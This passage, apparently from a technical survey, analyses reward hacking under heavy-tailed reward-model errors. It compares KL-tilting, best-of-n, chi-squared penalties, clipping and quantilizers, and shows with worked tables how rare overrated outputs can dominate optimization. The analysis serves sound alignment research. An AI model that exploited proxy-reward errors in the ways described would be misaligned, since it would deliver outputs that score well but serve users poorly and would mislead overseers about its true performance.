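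Dependence between error and value can undo this even with normal errors. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V is standard normal, the error is normal with variance 4 for outputs with V between −1 and 1, and all other outputs have no error. Errors average zero at every level of V, but the highest scores come mostly from outputs with V between −1 and 1 and large errors. Under the tilt, the average of V therefore approaches 1 as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why earlier experiments found declining true quality, since the reward models they examined appeared light-tailed.

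### The construction with numbers

Take proxy scores with a Pareto tail at α = 2 and a minimum of 1. The mean is 2, and the probability of a score above 10,000 is 10⁻⁸. Set c = 10 and t = 10,000, which raises that probability to 10⁻³. Scores above 10,000 average 20,000, so the mean rises by about 20. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(100,000) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

Every output above the threshold has a weight of 100,000. If the true value lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most 0.001, because the construction moves only that much probability.

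For comparison, the KL formula gives 0.193 nats for best-of-2, about 18 times as much, and best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any output. Best-of-n needs at least 100,000 draws to reach a weight of 100,000, and the formula then gives 10.5 nats. With 100 draws, its chance of returning a score above 10,000 is one in a million.

Higher thresholds make the contrast stronger. With c fixed at 10:

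| Threshold t | Probability above t, before and after | Weight above t | Rise in mean score | KL cost (nats) | KL formula for best-of-n with that weight cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ → 0.1 | 1,000 | 19.8 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ → 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 20 | 0.0105 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² → 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 20 | 0.00015 | 15.1 |

If only one output in 1,000 comes from the tail, even a weight of 100,000 adds little to the KL divergence, which is the average of log w. A KL budget therefore doesn't cap the weight of rare outputs, whereas best-of-n caps it at n. The mean score can also rise without limit while the KL divergence falls. For example, raising the probability of a score above 10¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ adds 200 to the mean and less than a millionth of a nat to the KL divergence.

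Tails that are heavy but lighter than a power law cause the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider n draws with P(X > x) = exp(−x^θ), where θ is below 1. A program returns the largest draw with probability c/log n and a random draw otherwise. As n grows, the mutual information between its choice and the draws (the average information, in nats, that one gives about the other) stays bounded, but the average returned value grows at least like (log n)^(1/θ − 1). The output distribution is a mixture of the base and best-of-n, with weight c/log n on best-of-n. Since best-of-n has a KL divergence from the base of at most log n, the mixture's is at most c.

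Plain best-of-n can't produce an unlimited average proxy score at a fixed n. For tails of this type, Zhang and colleagues prove that it raises the average by at most order (log n)^(1/θ). Their bound doesn't cover Pareto tails, but if scores are never negative, the weight cap more crudely limits the best-of-n average to n times the base average.

### Whether training would find these policies

Training may not end at a harmful low-KL policy even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues describe these as one family of high-scoring policies, not a unique optimum. They think that with a fixed β, the average score and the KL divergence are more likely to both go to infinity, which could allow the true value to grow too. The outcome depends on how the training algorithm searches. In the Pareto example, a run that started by sampling from the base model would need about 100 million draws to get one score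 above 10,000.

They are more pessimistic about training with a KL cap, or with a β adjusted automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target, as in some early work on language models. Their toy model varies three quantities: the true quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of responses that exploit the reward model, and the size of the error on those responses. Once the average proxy score is large, lowering quality frees up KL budget with almost no loss of score. In the Pareto example, the construction gains about 1,900 points of average score per nat, whereas a true value between 0 and 1 can add at most one point, however much of the budget goes to quality.

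By this argument, the risk comes from the objective, so a better optimizer would be more likely to find the harmful policies. The argument is informal, though, and a particular training run might behave differently.

### When best-of-n and tilting nearly coincide

Best-of-n and tilting can nevertheless produce very similar distributions. Yang and colleagues show that if a distribution's KL divergence from the reference distribution is no larger than the tilt's, and its average score is within ε of the tilt's, then its KL divergence from the tilt is at most ε/β. This again follows from the rewritten objective, in which a distribution's shortfall from the optimum equals β times its KL divergence from the tilt.

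They apply this result to best-of-n in a simplified model. A text has m tokens, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and its score is the sum of bounded token scores. With n = exp(mδ) draws and a KL budget of mδ, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. The total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than m. The number of draws is also large, about 22,000 for a text of 100 tokens at δ = 0.1 nats per token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to tokens that depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a score that adds up over neighboring contexts.

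Both models rule out heavy tails by assumption. When a score is a sum of many small bounded terms, a text can reach an extreme total only if many of its terms are high at once. A reward model that gives a whole answer a badly wrong score because of one strange phrase doesn't fit this assumption.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods numerically, without taking the limit of long texts. They generated random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs and used the logarithms of a second random distribution as scores. The divergence between best-of-n and the tilt stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. A theorem by Balasundaram and Rameshwar may explain why it was so small. They prove that, for a single draw with continuous scores, the two methods match exactly only if the scores have a finite ceiling and an exponential tail below it. This case is the log-rank identity of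 the previous section, up to a shift and a change of scale. Logarithms of uniform random numbers have this shape, so scores generated similarly would be close to the case where the methods match. Scores with a heavy upper tail have no ceiling, so they never meet the condition.

Mroueh's bound for scores between −M and M loosens as the KL budget rises, because a larger budget weakens the penalty and so increases the exponential factor. For scores uniform between −1 and 1, with n = 7 and a KL budget of log 7, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt is about 0.5 nats, while the bound exceeds a billion.

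His results on average scores are more useful. Call a distribution of scores sub-Gaussian if, for every s, the base average of exp(s × (U − mean)) is at most exp(s²σ²/2), the value for a normal distribution with variance σ². The inequality that gave Theorem 2 then limits the rise in the average score to β·KL + σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that makes this smallest gives

rise in average score ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

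This square-root law applies to best-of-n, tilting and any other method. For somewhat heavier tails, of the gamma or exponential type, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. Both versions require the base average of exp(sU) to be finite for some positive s. With a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite for every positive s, so neither version applies.

A comparison at the KL divergence of best-of-100, 3.615 nats, shows how the two methods separate:

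| Base scores | Average under best-of-100 | Highest possible average at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 5.19 | 6.48 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 17.7 | no limit |

For normal scores, best-of-100 achieves 93 percent of the possible gain, which helps explain why it does so well on plots of reward against KL divergence. For Pareto scores, the KL-constrained optimum it is supposed to approximate doesn't exist. Failing to maximize the score under the KL constraint is then an advantage, at least if the extreme scores are errors.

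### Clipped and squashed scores

Limiting the scores to a bounded interval before tilting removes their heavy tails. If the interval has length R, no two weights differ by a factor of more than exp(R/β). Since the weights average 1, the smallest is at most 1, so the largest is at most exp(R/β). The bound on harm from the previous section then applies with exp(R/β) in place of n. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

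The cap can still be very loose. For scores between 0 and 1, it is 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. Clipping adds a second cap that doesn't depend on β. If a share q of base outputs reaches the ceiling, they all receive the same weight, which cannot exceed 1/q. As β goes to zero, the clipped tilt samples only from those outputs, which makes it a quantilizer.

In the three-output example, clipping scores at 1 raises the tilt's average true value at β = 1 from 0.30 to 0.58. The average stays at 0.58 if C's raw score rises to 30. The ceiling works because it equals the highest accurate score. With a ceiling of 10 and a raw score of 30, C would get more than 99.9 percent of the probability.

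Clipping discards the order of outputs above the ceiling, and choosing the ceiling requires some idea of where scores stop being informative. In the earlier example with Pareto errors at α = 2, 40 percent of the base answers are correct. If β goes to zero after clipping, the chance of a correct answer is 73 percent with a ceiling of 2, 60 percent with a ceiling of 3 and 45 percent with a ceiling of 10. Setting a high ceiling to preserve distinctions among the best answers therefore loses most of the benefit of clipping.

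A smooth squashing function, such as the logistic function, keeps the order of the scores but shrinks the differences at the top. It maps scores of 3 and 30 to 0.953 and almost exactly 1. At β = 0.1, the output that scored 30 then gets about 1.6 times the weight of the one that scored 3, compared with e²⁷⁰ times under the raw scores. Best-of-n is again unaffected because the order doesn't change.

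The squashing must apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a bounded function to the average score instead, because beyond some point raising the average further barely increases the objective. A policy can reach that point by giving a tiny probability to outputs with enormous errors, and the only way to improve the objective is then to reduce the KL divergence. Nearly optimal policies would therefore have a true value close to the base model's.

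Large scores can also be accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward introduces an error because it removes any incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. But they cite Atari games, where researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1, as a case where reshaping the reward need not do harm.

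## Chi-squared weights under extreme proxy errors

An alternative to clipping is to leave the scores unchanged and use a penalty that rises faster than the KL penalty for large weights. *InferenceTimePessimism*, a method Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a chi-squared penalty when selecting among sampled outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a chi-squared term to the training loss.

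### Deriving the weights

With a penalty of strength β, the developer maximizes

J(π) = (average of U under π) − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π0).

The average of U under π is the base average of w·U, and the chi-squared divergence is the base average of w² minus 1. Because the weights average 1, we can subtract any constant ν from every score and add it back outside:

J(π) = ν + β/2 + base average of [w·(U − ν) − (β/2)·w²].

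For each output, the expression in square brackets is a downward parabola in w with its peak at (U − ν)/β. A weight can't be negative, so for outputs that score below ν the best choice is zero. The optimal weights are therefore

w = (U − ν)/β above the cutoff ν, and 0 below it.

The cutoff ν must make the weights average 1, so the base average of max(0, U − ν) must equal β. If U has a finite mean, this average falls continuously to zero as ν rises, so exactly one cutoff works for each β. A weaker penalty means a higher cutoff. If the penalty is strong enough that no output falls below the cutoff, ν is the mean score minus β. In the three-output example with β = 1, this gives ν = −0.3 and the same weights as before.

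Statisticians also solve this problem when they study rare disasters. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) looks for the worst-case average among all distributions within some distance of a fitted model. With KL divergence as the distance, the worst case has exponential weights. With the Rényi divergence of order 2, the weights are linear above a cutoff. This divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so limiting it is equivalent to limiting chi-squared.

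### Conventions for the penalty

Values of β from different papers are not directly comparable. In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, but their objective uses the average of w under π, which is 1 + χ² in the notation here. They point out that the scaling and the shift don't matter for a penalty, but the same β is twice as strong without the one half, and the weights have slope 1/(2β). The 2025 paper uses the one half throughout, so its β has the same meaning as here.

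*Best-of-Tails* omits the one half and ν, giving weights proportional to U/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. If scores are never negative, λ cancels when the weights are rescaled to average 1, leaving U divided by its mean for every λ. Another formula in the paper uses 1 + U/λ, which depends on λ after rescaling but also approaches U divided by its mean as λ approaches 0. In the three-output example, those limiting weights are 0, 1.43 and 4.29, whereas the exact optimum puts all the probability on C when β is 0.2 or less.

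With the cutoff included, taking the penalty to zero leads to the highest-scoring output, as it does under tilting. This affects the paper's conclusion that linear weights have built-in protection because they stay a limited distance from the base even in that limit.

### Linear growth without a ceiling

Unlike best-of-n, chi-squared weights depend on the size of the score and have no fixed maximum. But they grow much more slowly than exponential weights. In the previous section's example of one output with a base probability of 10⁻⁸ and a score of 10,000, tilting nearly always returned that output at β = 400. Under the chi-squared penalty its weight is about 1 + 10,000/β, so its probability is about 10⁻⁴/β:

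| β | Probability of the extreme output, chi-squared weights |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00003 percent |
| 1 | 0.01 percent |
| 0.01 | 1 percent |
| 0.001 | 10 percent |

There is no sudden jump, and β = 1 still allows useful selection among ordinary outputs. Two outputs that score −0.5 and 0.5 get weights of about 0.5 and 1.5.

More generally, if an output has base probability p and a score M far above the rest, chi-squared weights give it a probability of about pM/β, as long as this is small. Best-of-n gives it at most np. Chi-squared weights therefore put less probability on the outlier than best-of-n does when M/β is below n, and more when it is above.

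If all scores lie between 0 and R, the cutoff is at least −β, so no weight exceeds 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 21, compared with 485 million for tilting.

The cutoff causes a problem for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and infers the difference between their scores from their weights. An answer with a weight of zero could have any score below ν, so DPO can't determine the difference. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to the chi-squared penalty, and the optimal weights then satisfy w + log w = (U − constant)/β. The logarithm keeps every weight positive but has little effect on large weights, which remain nearly linear in the score. Huang and colleagues prove that the largest weight is still at most of order 1 + R/β.

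### The second-moment condition

Putting the optimal weights back into the objective gives its best value:

J = ν + β/2 + (base average of max(0, U − ν)²) / (2β).

Finding the cutoff required only a finite mean, but this formula also requires the upper tail of U to have a finite second moment. If that moment is infinite and we allow only outputs that score at most t, as in the previous section, the best value of the penalized objective grows without limit as t rises. Without that restriction, the objective therefore has no maximum at any β.

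For a Pareto tail, the condition is α > 2. When α is between 1 and 2, some cutoff still makes the weights average 1, but those weights give an infinite average proxy score and an infinite penalty, so they don't solve the problem. Log-normal scores have finite moments of every order. The chi-squared objective therefore has an optimum for them at every β, while the KL objective has none at any β.

A finite variance also limits what any method can do with a chi-squared budget. The rise in the average score is the base average of (w − 1)·(U − mean), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

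rise in average score ≤ (standard deviation of U) × √χ².

This is the chi-squared counterpart of the square-root law for KL divergence, but it needs only finite variance. As the budget goes to zero, the average score must return to its base level. Similarly, in learning theory, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) includes a bound on a predictor's error that uses chi-squared instead of the usual KL divergence and assumes only that the losses have finite variance.

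For example, if scores follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, then at β = 0.02 the cutoff is 5, and only 0.8 percent of base outputs keep any probability. The average score is 15 and the chi-squared divergence is 499. Best-of-1,000 has the same divergence but an average score of 13.5. The chi-squared average is higher because very high scores get more weight. An output that scores 25 has a weight of 1,000, and one that scores 1,000 has a weight of nearly 50,000. Scores above 1,000 are about 75 times as likely as under best-of-1,000.

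### The cost of raising the tail to c/t

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail by raising the probability of a score above t to c/t, and they left open whether another penalty would do better. For chi-squared we can calculate the cost of the same move. If it raises the probability above t from p to q, every output above t gets a weight of q/p, every output below gets (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the divergence is

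χ² = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

With a Pareto tail, p = t^(−α). Setting q = c/t gives a cost of about

c² · t^(α−2).

The table shows the cost for c = 10. The mean score rises by about 15, 20 and 30 in the three columns.

| Threshold t | χ² at α = 3 | χ² at α = 2 | χ² at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 100 | 0.1 |

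The KL divergence goes to zero in all three columns, but the chi-squared divergence does so only when α is below 2. In that case the chi-squared penalty fails just as KL does, because the mean score rises without limit while the divergence goes to zero if c grows slowly enough with t. When α is above 2, achieving the same gain at a higher threshold requires a larger chi-squared divergence. Kwa and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail has α = 3. They increase the probability of the upper tail to t^(−0.8), which makes the mean grow without limit. The chi-squared divergence in this example grows like t^1.4.

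At α = 2 the χ² divergence stays at c², so a fixed budget limits the gain from moving probability above a single high threshold. With a budget of χ² = 1, this raises the mean by about 2. Spreading the extra probability over many score levels works better. Because the variance is infinite, the penalty still fails to limit the gain, although the gain grows extremely slowly. With the same budget, weights that are linear up to a score of t, and zero beyond it, raise the mean by 3.8 at t = 10⁴, 5.7 at t = 10⁸ and 8.3 at t = 10¹⁶.

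Best-of-n has a finite average proxy score whenever the base distribution does, so for Pareto scores the average is finite for every α above 1. At α = 1.5, neither penalized objective has a maximum, but best-of-100 has an average score of about 58.

### How much heavier the tail can get

The same formula also limits how likely an extreme score can become when χ² is bounded. If χ² is at most D, the probability of a score above t is at most about √(D·p), or √D · t^(−α/2) for a Pareto tail. The tail index can therefore fall from α to α/2 but no further. A mean is finite only if the index is above 1, so a finite mean in the worst case again requires α > 2. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the index can halve for a broad class of distributions, and *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) obtains the same factor from a general formula. Blanchet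 and Murthy also show that under a KL limit the tail can decay as slowly as a power of log t.

For Pareto scores with α = 3, the base probability of a score above 1,000 is one in a billion. Limiting the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution to 1 keeps this probability to at most about 3 in 100,000, whereas limiting the KL divergence to 1 nat allows it to rise to about 6 percent.

A smaller budget reduces these probabilities but doesn't change how heavy the tail can become. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, prove this for a family of measures that includes KL and chi-squared. Around any distribution with a heavier-than-exponential tail, even a tiny KL budget allows distributions with infinite means. Around a log-normal distribution, a chi-squared budget allows heavier log-normals with less than twice the original's variance on the log scale, but no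 power laws. They consider this too restrictive for risk managers, who may have underestimated the tail of their losses. A developer who wants to keep extreme reward errors rare would see the same restriction as an advantage.

### A finite optimum can still favor errors

A finite second moment guarantees that an optimum exists, but not that its outputs are good. The earlier model, whose base answers are correct 40 percent of the time and whose Pareto error is independent, shows this at α = 3. As the chi-squared penalty weakens, accuracy rises to a peak of about 76 percent at β = 0.44, then falls to 51 percent at β = 0.025 and 45 percent at β = 0.0055, and approaches 40 percent as β goes to zero. Accuracy falls because the cutoff moves into the range where scores no longer indicate correctness.

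While no output falls below the cutoff, the effect on the true value has a simple formula:

change in average V = (covariance of V and U under the base distribution) / β.

If the error is independent of V, the covariance equals the variance of V, so the true value always rises in this range. Dependent errors can make the covariance negative. In the three-output example, the covariance is 0.12, which explains the rise from 0.40 to 0.52 at β = 1. If C scores 30, the covariance is −0.96, and even a strong chi-squared penalty makes the average answer worse.

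### The cost when scores are accurate

Linear weights also limit the weight on a high score when that score is correct. If scores are standard normal, giving each rule an average proxy score of 2 requires β = 0.5 for tilting, n = 27 for best-of-n, and β = 0.065 with a cutoff of 1.13 for chi-squared.

| Score | Tilting weight | Chi-squared weight | Best-of-27 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 13 | 15 |
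| 3 | 55 | 29 | 26 |
| 4 | 403 | 44 | 27 |
| 10 | 66 million | 137 | 27 |

Tilting favors an output that scores 4 over one that scores 3 by a factor of 7.4, while chi-squared weights favor it by a factor of only 1.5. Best-of-27 barely distinguishes the two. If the scores are accurate, tilting is better than chi-squared weighting at finding rare, excellent answers. *Best-of-Tails* reaches a similar conclusion for bounded scores when outputs near the maximum are rare, although its formula without the cutoff makes linear weights look less selective than they can be.

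## Three rules compared on one contaminated distribution

A single invented distribution can show how differently the three rules respond to rare, badly overrated outputs. All the results follow from the weight formulas already derived.

### Equal performance without errors

Suppose that the true value V is uniform on [0, 1] under the base distribution and that the reward model makes no errors, so U = V. A base output is then worth 0.5 on average. The following settings raise that average to 0.90 under each rule:

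| | Best-of-9 | Tilting, β = 0.1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Largest weight | 9 | 10 | 6.7 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 3.76 | 4.00 | 3.44 |

Tilting necessarily has the smallest KL divergence and chi-squared weighting the smallest chi-squared divergence, because each rule minimizes that divergence for a given average score. Best-of-9 comes second on both. The differences in this table are too small to be a strong reason to prefer one rule.

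### One corrupted output in 1,000

Now suppose one base output in 1,000 is corrupted, with a true value of 0 and a proxy score of M, where M is above 1. The other 999 outputs and the settings are unchanged. Each cell gives the probability that the rule returns a corrupted output, with the average true value in parentheses.

| Score M | Tilting, β = 0.1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.045 | Best-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
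| 1.1 | 2.6% (0.876) | 0.9% (0.892) | 0.9% (0.892) |
| 1.5 | 60% (0.362) | 1.8% (0.885) | 0.9% (0.892) |
| 2 | 99.5% (0.004) | 2.9% (0.875) | 0.9% (0.892) |
| 10 | 100% (0.000) | 21% (0.723) | 0.9% (0.892) |
| 46 | 100% (0.000) | 100% (0.000) | 0.9% (0.892) |

Even a moderate error can ruin tilting. At M = 1.5, the corrupted outputs score only half a point above the best clean ones, but tilting returns them more than half the time, and its average true value falls below the base distribution's 0.50. Chi-squared weighting loses little at M = 2 and a fifth of its value at M = 10, but it also fails completely at M = 46.

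The best-of-9 column is constant because M doesn't affect the ranks. The chance that at least one of nine outputs is corrupted is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9 percent.

### When corrupted outputs take over

Let δ be the corrupted share of base outputs, here 0.001. Under tilting, the corrupted outputs contribute δ·exp(M/β) to the normalizing sum, and the clean ones contribute about β·exp(1/β). The two are equal when

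M = 1 + β·log(β/δ),

which is 1.46 in this example. The corrupted outputs therefore take over once their lead over the clean ones is of order β·log(1/δ). The logarithm makes rarity a poor defense. If the corrupted outputs were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would rise only to 2.15. When the error has a continuous heavy tail, some errors are large enough to pass this threshold at any β, which is how the catastrophic Goodhart result of Kwa and colleagues arises.

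Under chi-squared weighting, a corrupted output has weight (M − ν)/β, where ν is the cutoff. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, compares this cutoff to a water level. An output with a high enough score raises the level for everyone else. In this example the level is 0.70 without corruption, 0.73 at M = 10 and exactly 1 at M = 46, where the last clean output goes under. The general condition for a complete takeover is

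M = 1 + β/δ,

so the lead has to be of order β/δ. Rarity helps far more here than under tilting, since corruption a thousand times rarer requires a lead a thousand times larger.

For best-of-n, the probability of returning a corrupted output does not depend on M, and corrupted outputs become likely only when n is of order 1/δ. The table gives the point at which each rule returns a corrupted output half the time.

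| Corrupted share | Tilting, β = 0.1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.045 | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | M = 1.46 | M = 23.3 | n = 693 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | M = 2.15 | M ≈ 22,500 | n ≈ 693,000 |

Tilting's weakness comes from using raw scores; the exponential function alone would do little harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) assume that proxy scores are uniform on [0, 1], reasoning that any scores can be converted to ranks. If tilting used ranks here, the corrupted outputs would have rank 1 at every M, and the rule would return them 1 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

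The mean squared error of a reward model combines the size and frequency of its errors. At M = 10 it is about 0.1. A reward model that overrated one output in ten by one point would have the same mean squared error. If those outputs still outscored all the others, best-of-9 would return an overrated output 61 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent at M = 10. Huang and colleagues bound the loss that reward errors cause under best-of-n by a multiple of √(n × mean squared error). At M = 10 and n = 9, the square root is 0.95, while the actual loss is 0.008. The bound is loose because it must also hold for the reward model with frequent small errors.

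### Retuning the penalties

So far β has been fixed at the value chosen for clean scores, which puts the two penalties at a disadvantage. Under tilting, a developer who monitored the KL divergence would see it rise from 1.3 nats to 4.0 at M = 1.5 and 6.9 at M = 2, and would probably strengthen the penalty.

Suppose the developer raises β until the KL divergence is back at 1.31 nats, the value for best-of-9. At M = 2 this takes β = 0.24. Tilting then returns a corrupted output 21 percent of the time, and the average true value is 0.62. At M = 10 the figures are 27 percent and 0.40. The probability can't go much higher, because raising a share of 0.001 above 27 percent takes more than 1.31 nats. But at M = 10 the corrupted outputs account for nearly all of the divergence, so the rule barely selects among the clean ones, whose average true value is only 0.55.

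Restoring the chi-squared divergence to 3.44 works better. At M = 10 this requires β = 0.19. It reduces the probability of a corrupted output from 21 to 5 percent and raises the average true value from 0.72 to 0.76. With this budget, the probability of a corrupted output can't exceed 6 percent, whatever the score. But if M were extremely large, the average true value would fall to about 0.47, again because little of the budget would be left for the clean outputs.

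A developer who could measure true values might instead choose the setting with the highest average:

| | M = 2 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 0.676 (β ≈ 0.33) | 0.516 (β ≈ 3.3) |
| Chi-squared | 0.882 (β ≈ 0.027) | 0.777 (β ≈ 0.11) |
| Best-of-n | 0.939 (n = 31) | 0.939 (n = 31) |

At M = 10, the best tilt is hardly better than the base distribution. The best β depends on M for both penalties, and for tilting it changes by a factor of ten. A value tuned on one batch of errors may therefore be badly wrong for the next. The best n is the same in both columns.

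### How many draws to take

If none of the n draws is corrupted, the winner is worth n/(n + 1) on average, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The average true value is therefore

(1 − δ)^n · n/(n + 1).

| n | Probability of a corrupted output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.892 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.939 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.896 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.605 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.367 |

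From n = 693 onward, best-of-n is worse than a single draw from the base distribution.

To find the peak, consider one more draw after n clean ones. As Gui and colleagues note, an additional draw changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. With probability 1 − δ the new draw is clean, and it raises the average from n/(n + 1) to (n + 1)/(n + 2), a gain of 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). With probability δ it is corrupted and the program loses everything it had, n/(n + 1) on average. Multiplying each amount by its probability and comparing them shows that the extra draw is worthwhile exactly when

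(n + 1)² < 1/δ.

The best n is close to 1/√δ, because the gain from another draw shrinks like 1/n² while the risk that the draw is corrupted stays at δ. For δ = 0.001, the 31st draw helps because 31² = 961 is less than 1/δ = 1,000, and the 32nd hurts because 32² = 1,024 is greater. Extra draws stop helping long before corrupted outputs become likely, and at n = 31 the program still returns a clean output 97 percent of the time.

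A single peak like this is typical. Khalaf and colleagues prove that if the true value is bounded and never negative, its average under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. When the average rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

Testing small values of n does not reveal the threshold. In this example, every draw up to the 31st improves the average, and if one output in a million were corrupted, every draw up to the 999th would improve it. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, however many draws a test covers, some other reward model would produce almost the same curve over that range and later bring the average back to the base level. They also show that halving the share of corrupted outputs doubles the range of n over which the possible loss stays below a given amount.

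No value of n is safe for every reward model of a given quality. For any n, Huang and colleagues construct a case with three possible outputs in which the top-scoring output is overrated and has a base probability of 1/(2n). Best-of-n returns that output at least 39 percent of the time, as in the row for n = 500 above.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that corrupted outputs have a true value of 0. If their value were 0.5, the same as an average base output, the best n would be 45, and the average true value would fall toward 0.5 as n grew beyond that. If they were harmful, with a value of −8, the best n would be 10.

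Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found similarly small numbers for a related procedure, in which a program generates code until a solution passes a set of unit tests. They added 1 for a correct solution and subtracted up to 8 for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was finite and often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. The cause is somewhat different. Unit tests accept or reject solutions without ranking them, so a wrong solution can't displace a correct one that passed earlier. More attempts hurt because the problems that need them tend to be harder, and a passing solution to a harder problem is more likely to be wrong.

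The example also gives every prompt the same share of corrupted outputs. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 outputs is corrupted for one prompt in ten, and none are for the rest, which leaves the overall rate at 1 in 1,000. Best-of-1,000 then fails on nearly all of the affected prompts but does almost perfectly on the others, so its average is 0.90 instead of 0.37.

Every corrupted output also outscores every clean one, and the ranking of the three rules depends on this. If corrupted outputs instead scored 0.9, which is inside the clean range, their probability would be 0.37 percent under tilting, 0.39 percent under best-of-9 and 0.44 percent under chi-squared weighting. Tilting would then be slightly safer than the other two.

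At M = 10, the average proxy score is 10 under tilting, 2.8 under chi-squared weighting and 0.98 under best-of-9. If the rare outputs really were worth 10, these would also be the average true values, and best-of-9 would miss the best outputs 99 percent of the time.

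## What happens as n grows under heavy-tailed error

The cap of n on the weights protects against errors that are much rarer than 1 in n. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the ceiling of log n on the KL divergence disappears if n can grow, since log n has no limit. In the previous section's example, all corrupted outputs had the same score and became likely once n was near 1/δ. A continuous heavy tail has no such threshold. With a Pareto tail at α = 2, the 1-in-1,000 error is about three times as large as the 1-in-100 error, and errors grow by the same ratio each time they become ten times rarer.

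### How fast the proxy score grows

For Pareto scores with a minimum of 1, an output at rank u has a score of (1 − u)^(−1/α). Averaging this with the best-of-n weights gives the expected highest score:

∫₀¹ (1 − u)^(−1/α) · n·u^(n−1) du = Γ(n + 1)·Γ(1 − 1/α) / Γ(n + 1 − 1/α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large n the result is close to Γ(1 − 1/α)·n^(1/α). The formula requires α > 1.

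| n | Normal scores | Exponential scores, rate 1 | Pareto scores, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

Each hundredfold increase in n multiplies the Pareto average by ten. If the true value is bounded, nearly all of this growth must be error.

The average true value can return to its base level even if the proxy score grows more slowly. This happens for tails of the form exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, which are still heavy, when the errors are independent and the true value is bounded. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their logarithmic bound that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for tails of the form exp(−x^θ), but the bound limits only the proxy score.

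### Conditioning on a high score

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about the average true value of outputs whose proxy score is at least t, as t goes to infinity. A quantilizer with a fixed cutoff draws at random from these outputs. They suggest that this rule could also describe an agent that picks at random among all actions it considers good enough.

Their Theorem 5 assumes that:

- X and V are independent.
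- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x about twice as often as a single error does. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0.

As t grows, the average of V given a score of at least t approaches the base average of V, so in the limit, selecting for a high score does not raise the average of V. The proof also assumes that V has a density, although Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is unnecessary.

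Being subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, but Pareto and log-normal errors both meet it. For exponential errors with rate 1, the ratio of the probability that the sum of two independent errors exceeds x to the probability that a single error does is 1 + x. This ratio grows without limit because two moderate errors can easily combine into a large sum.

To prove the theorem, they divide the possible values of V into four ranges, using a function h(t) that grows slowly with t:

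1. If V is between −h(t) and h(t), the error has to supply almost the whole score. A heavy tail is nearly flat over such a short range, so the score says almost nothing about V. For Pareto errors with α = 2 and t = 1,000, an output with V = 10 needs an error above 990 instead of 1,000, which is only 2 percent more likely.
2. Values below −h(t) are rare to begin with, and the high score makes them rarer.
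3. If V is between h(t) and t − h(t), V and X must both be fairly large. The subexponential assumption makes this combination negligible.
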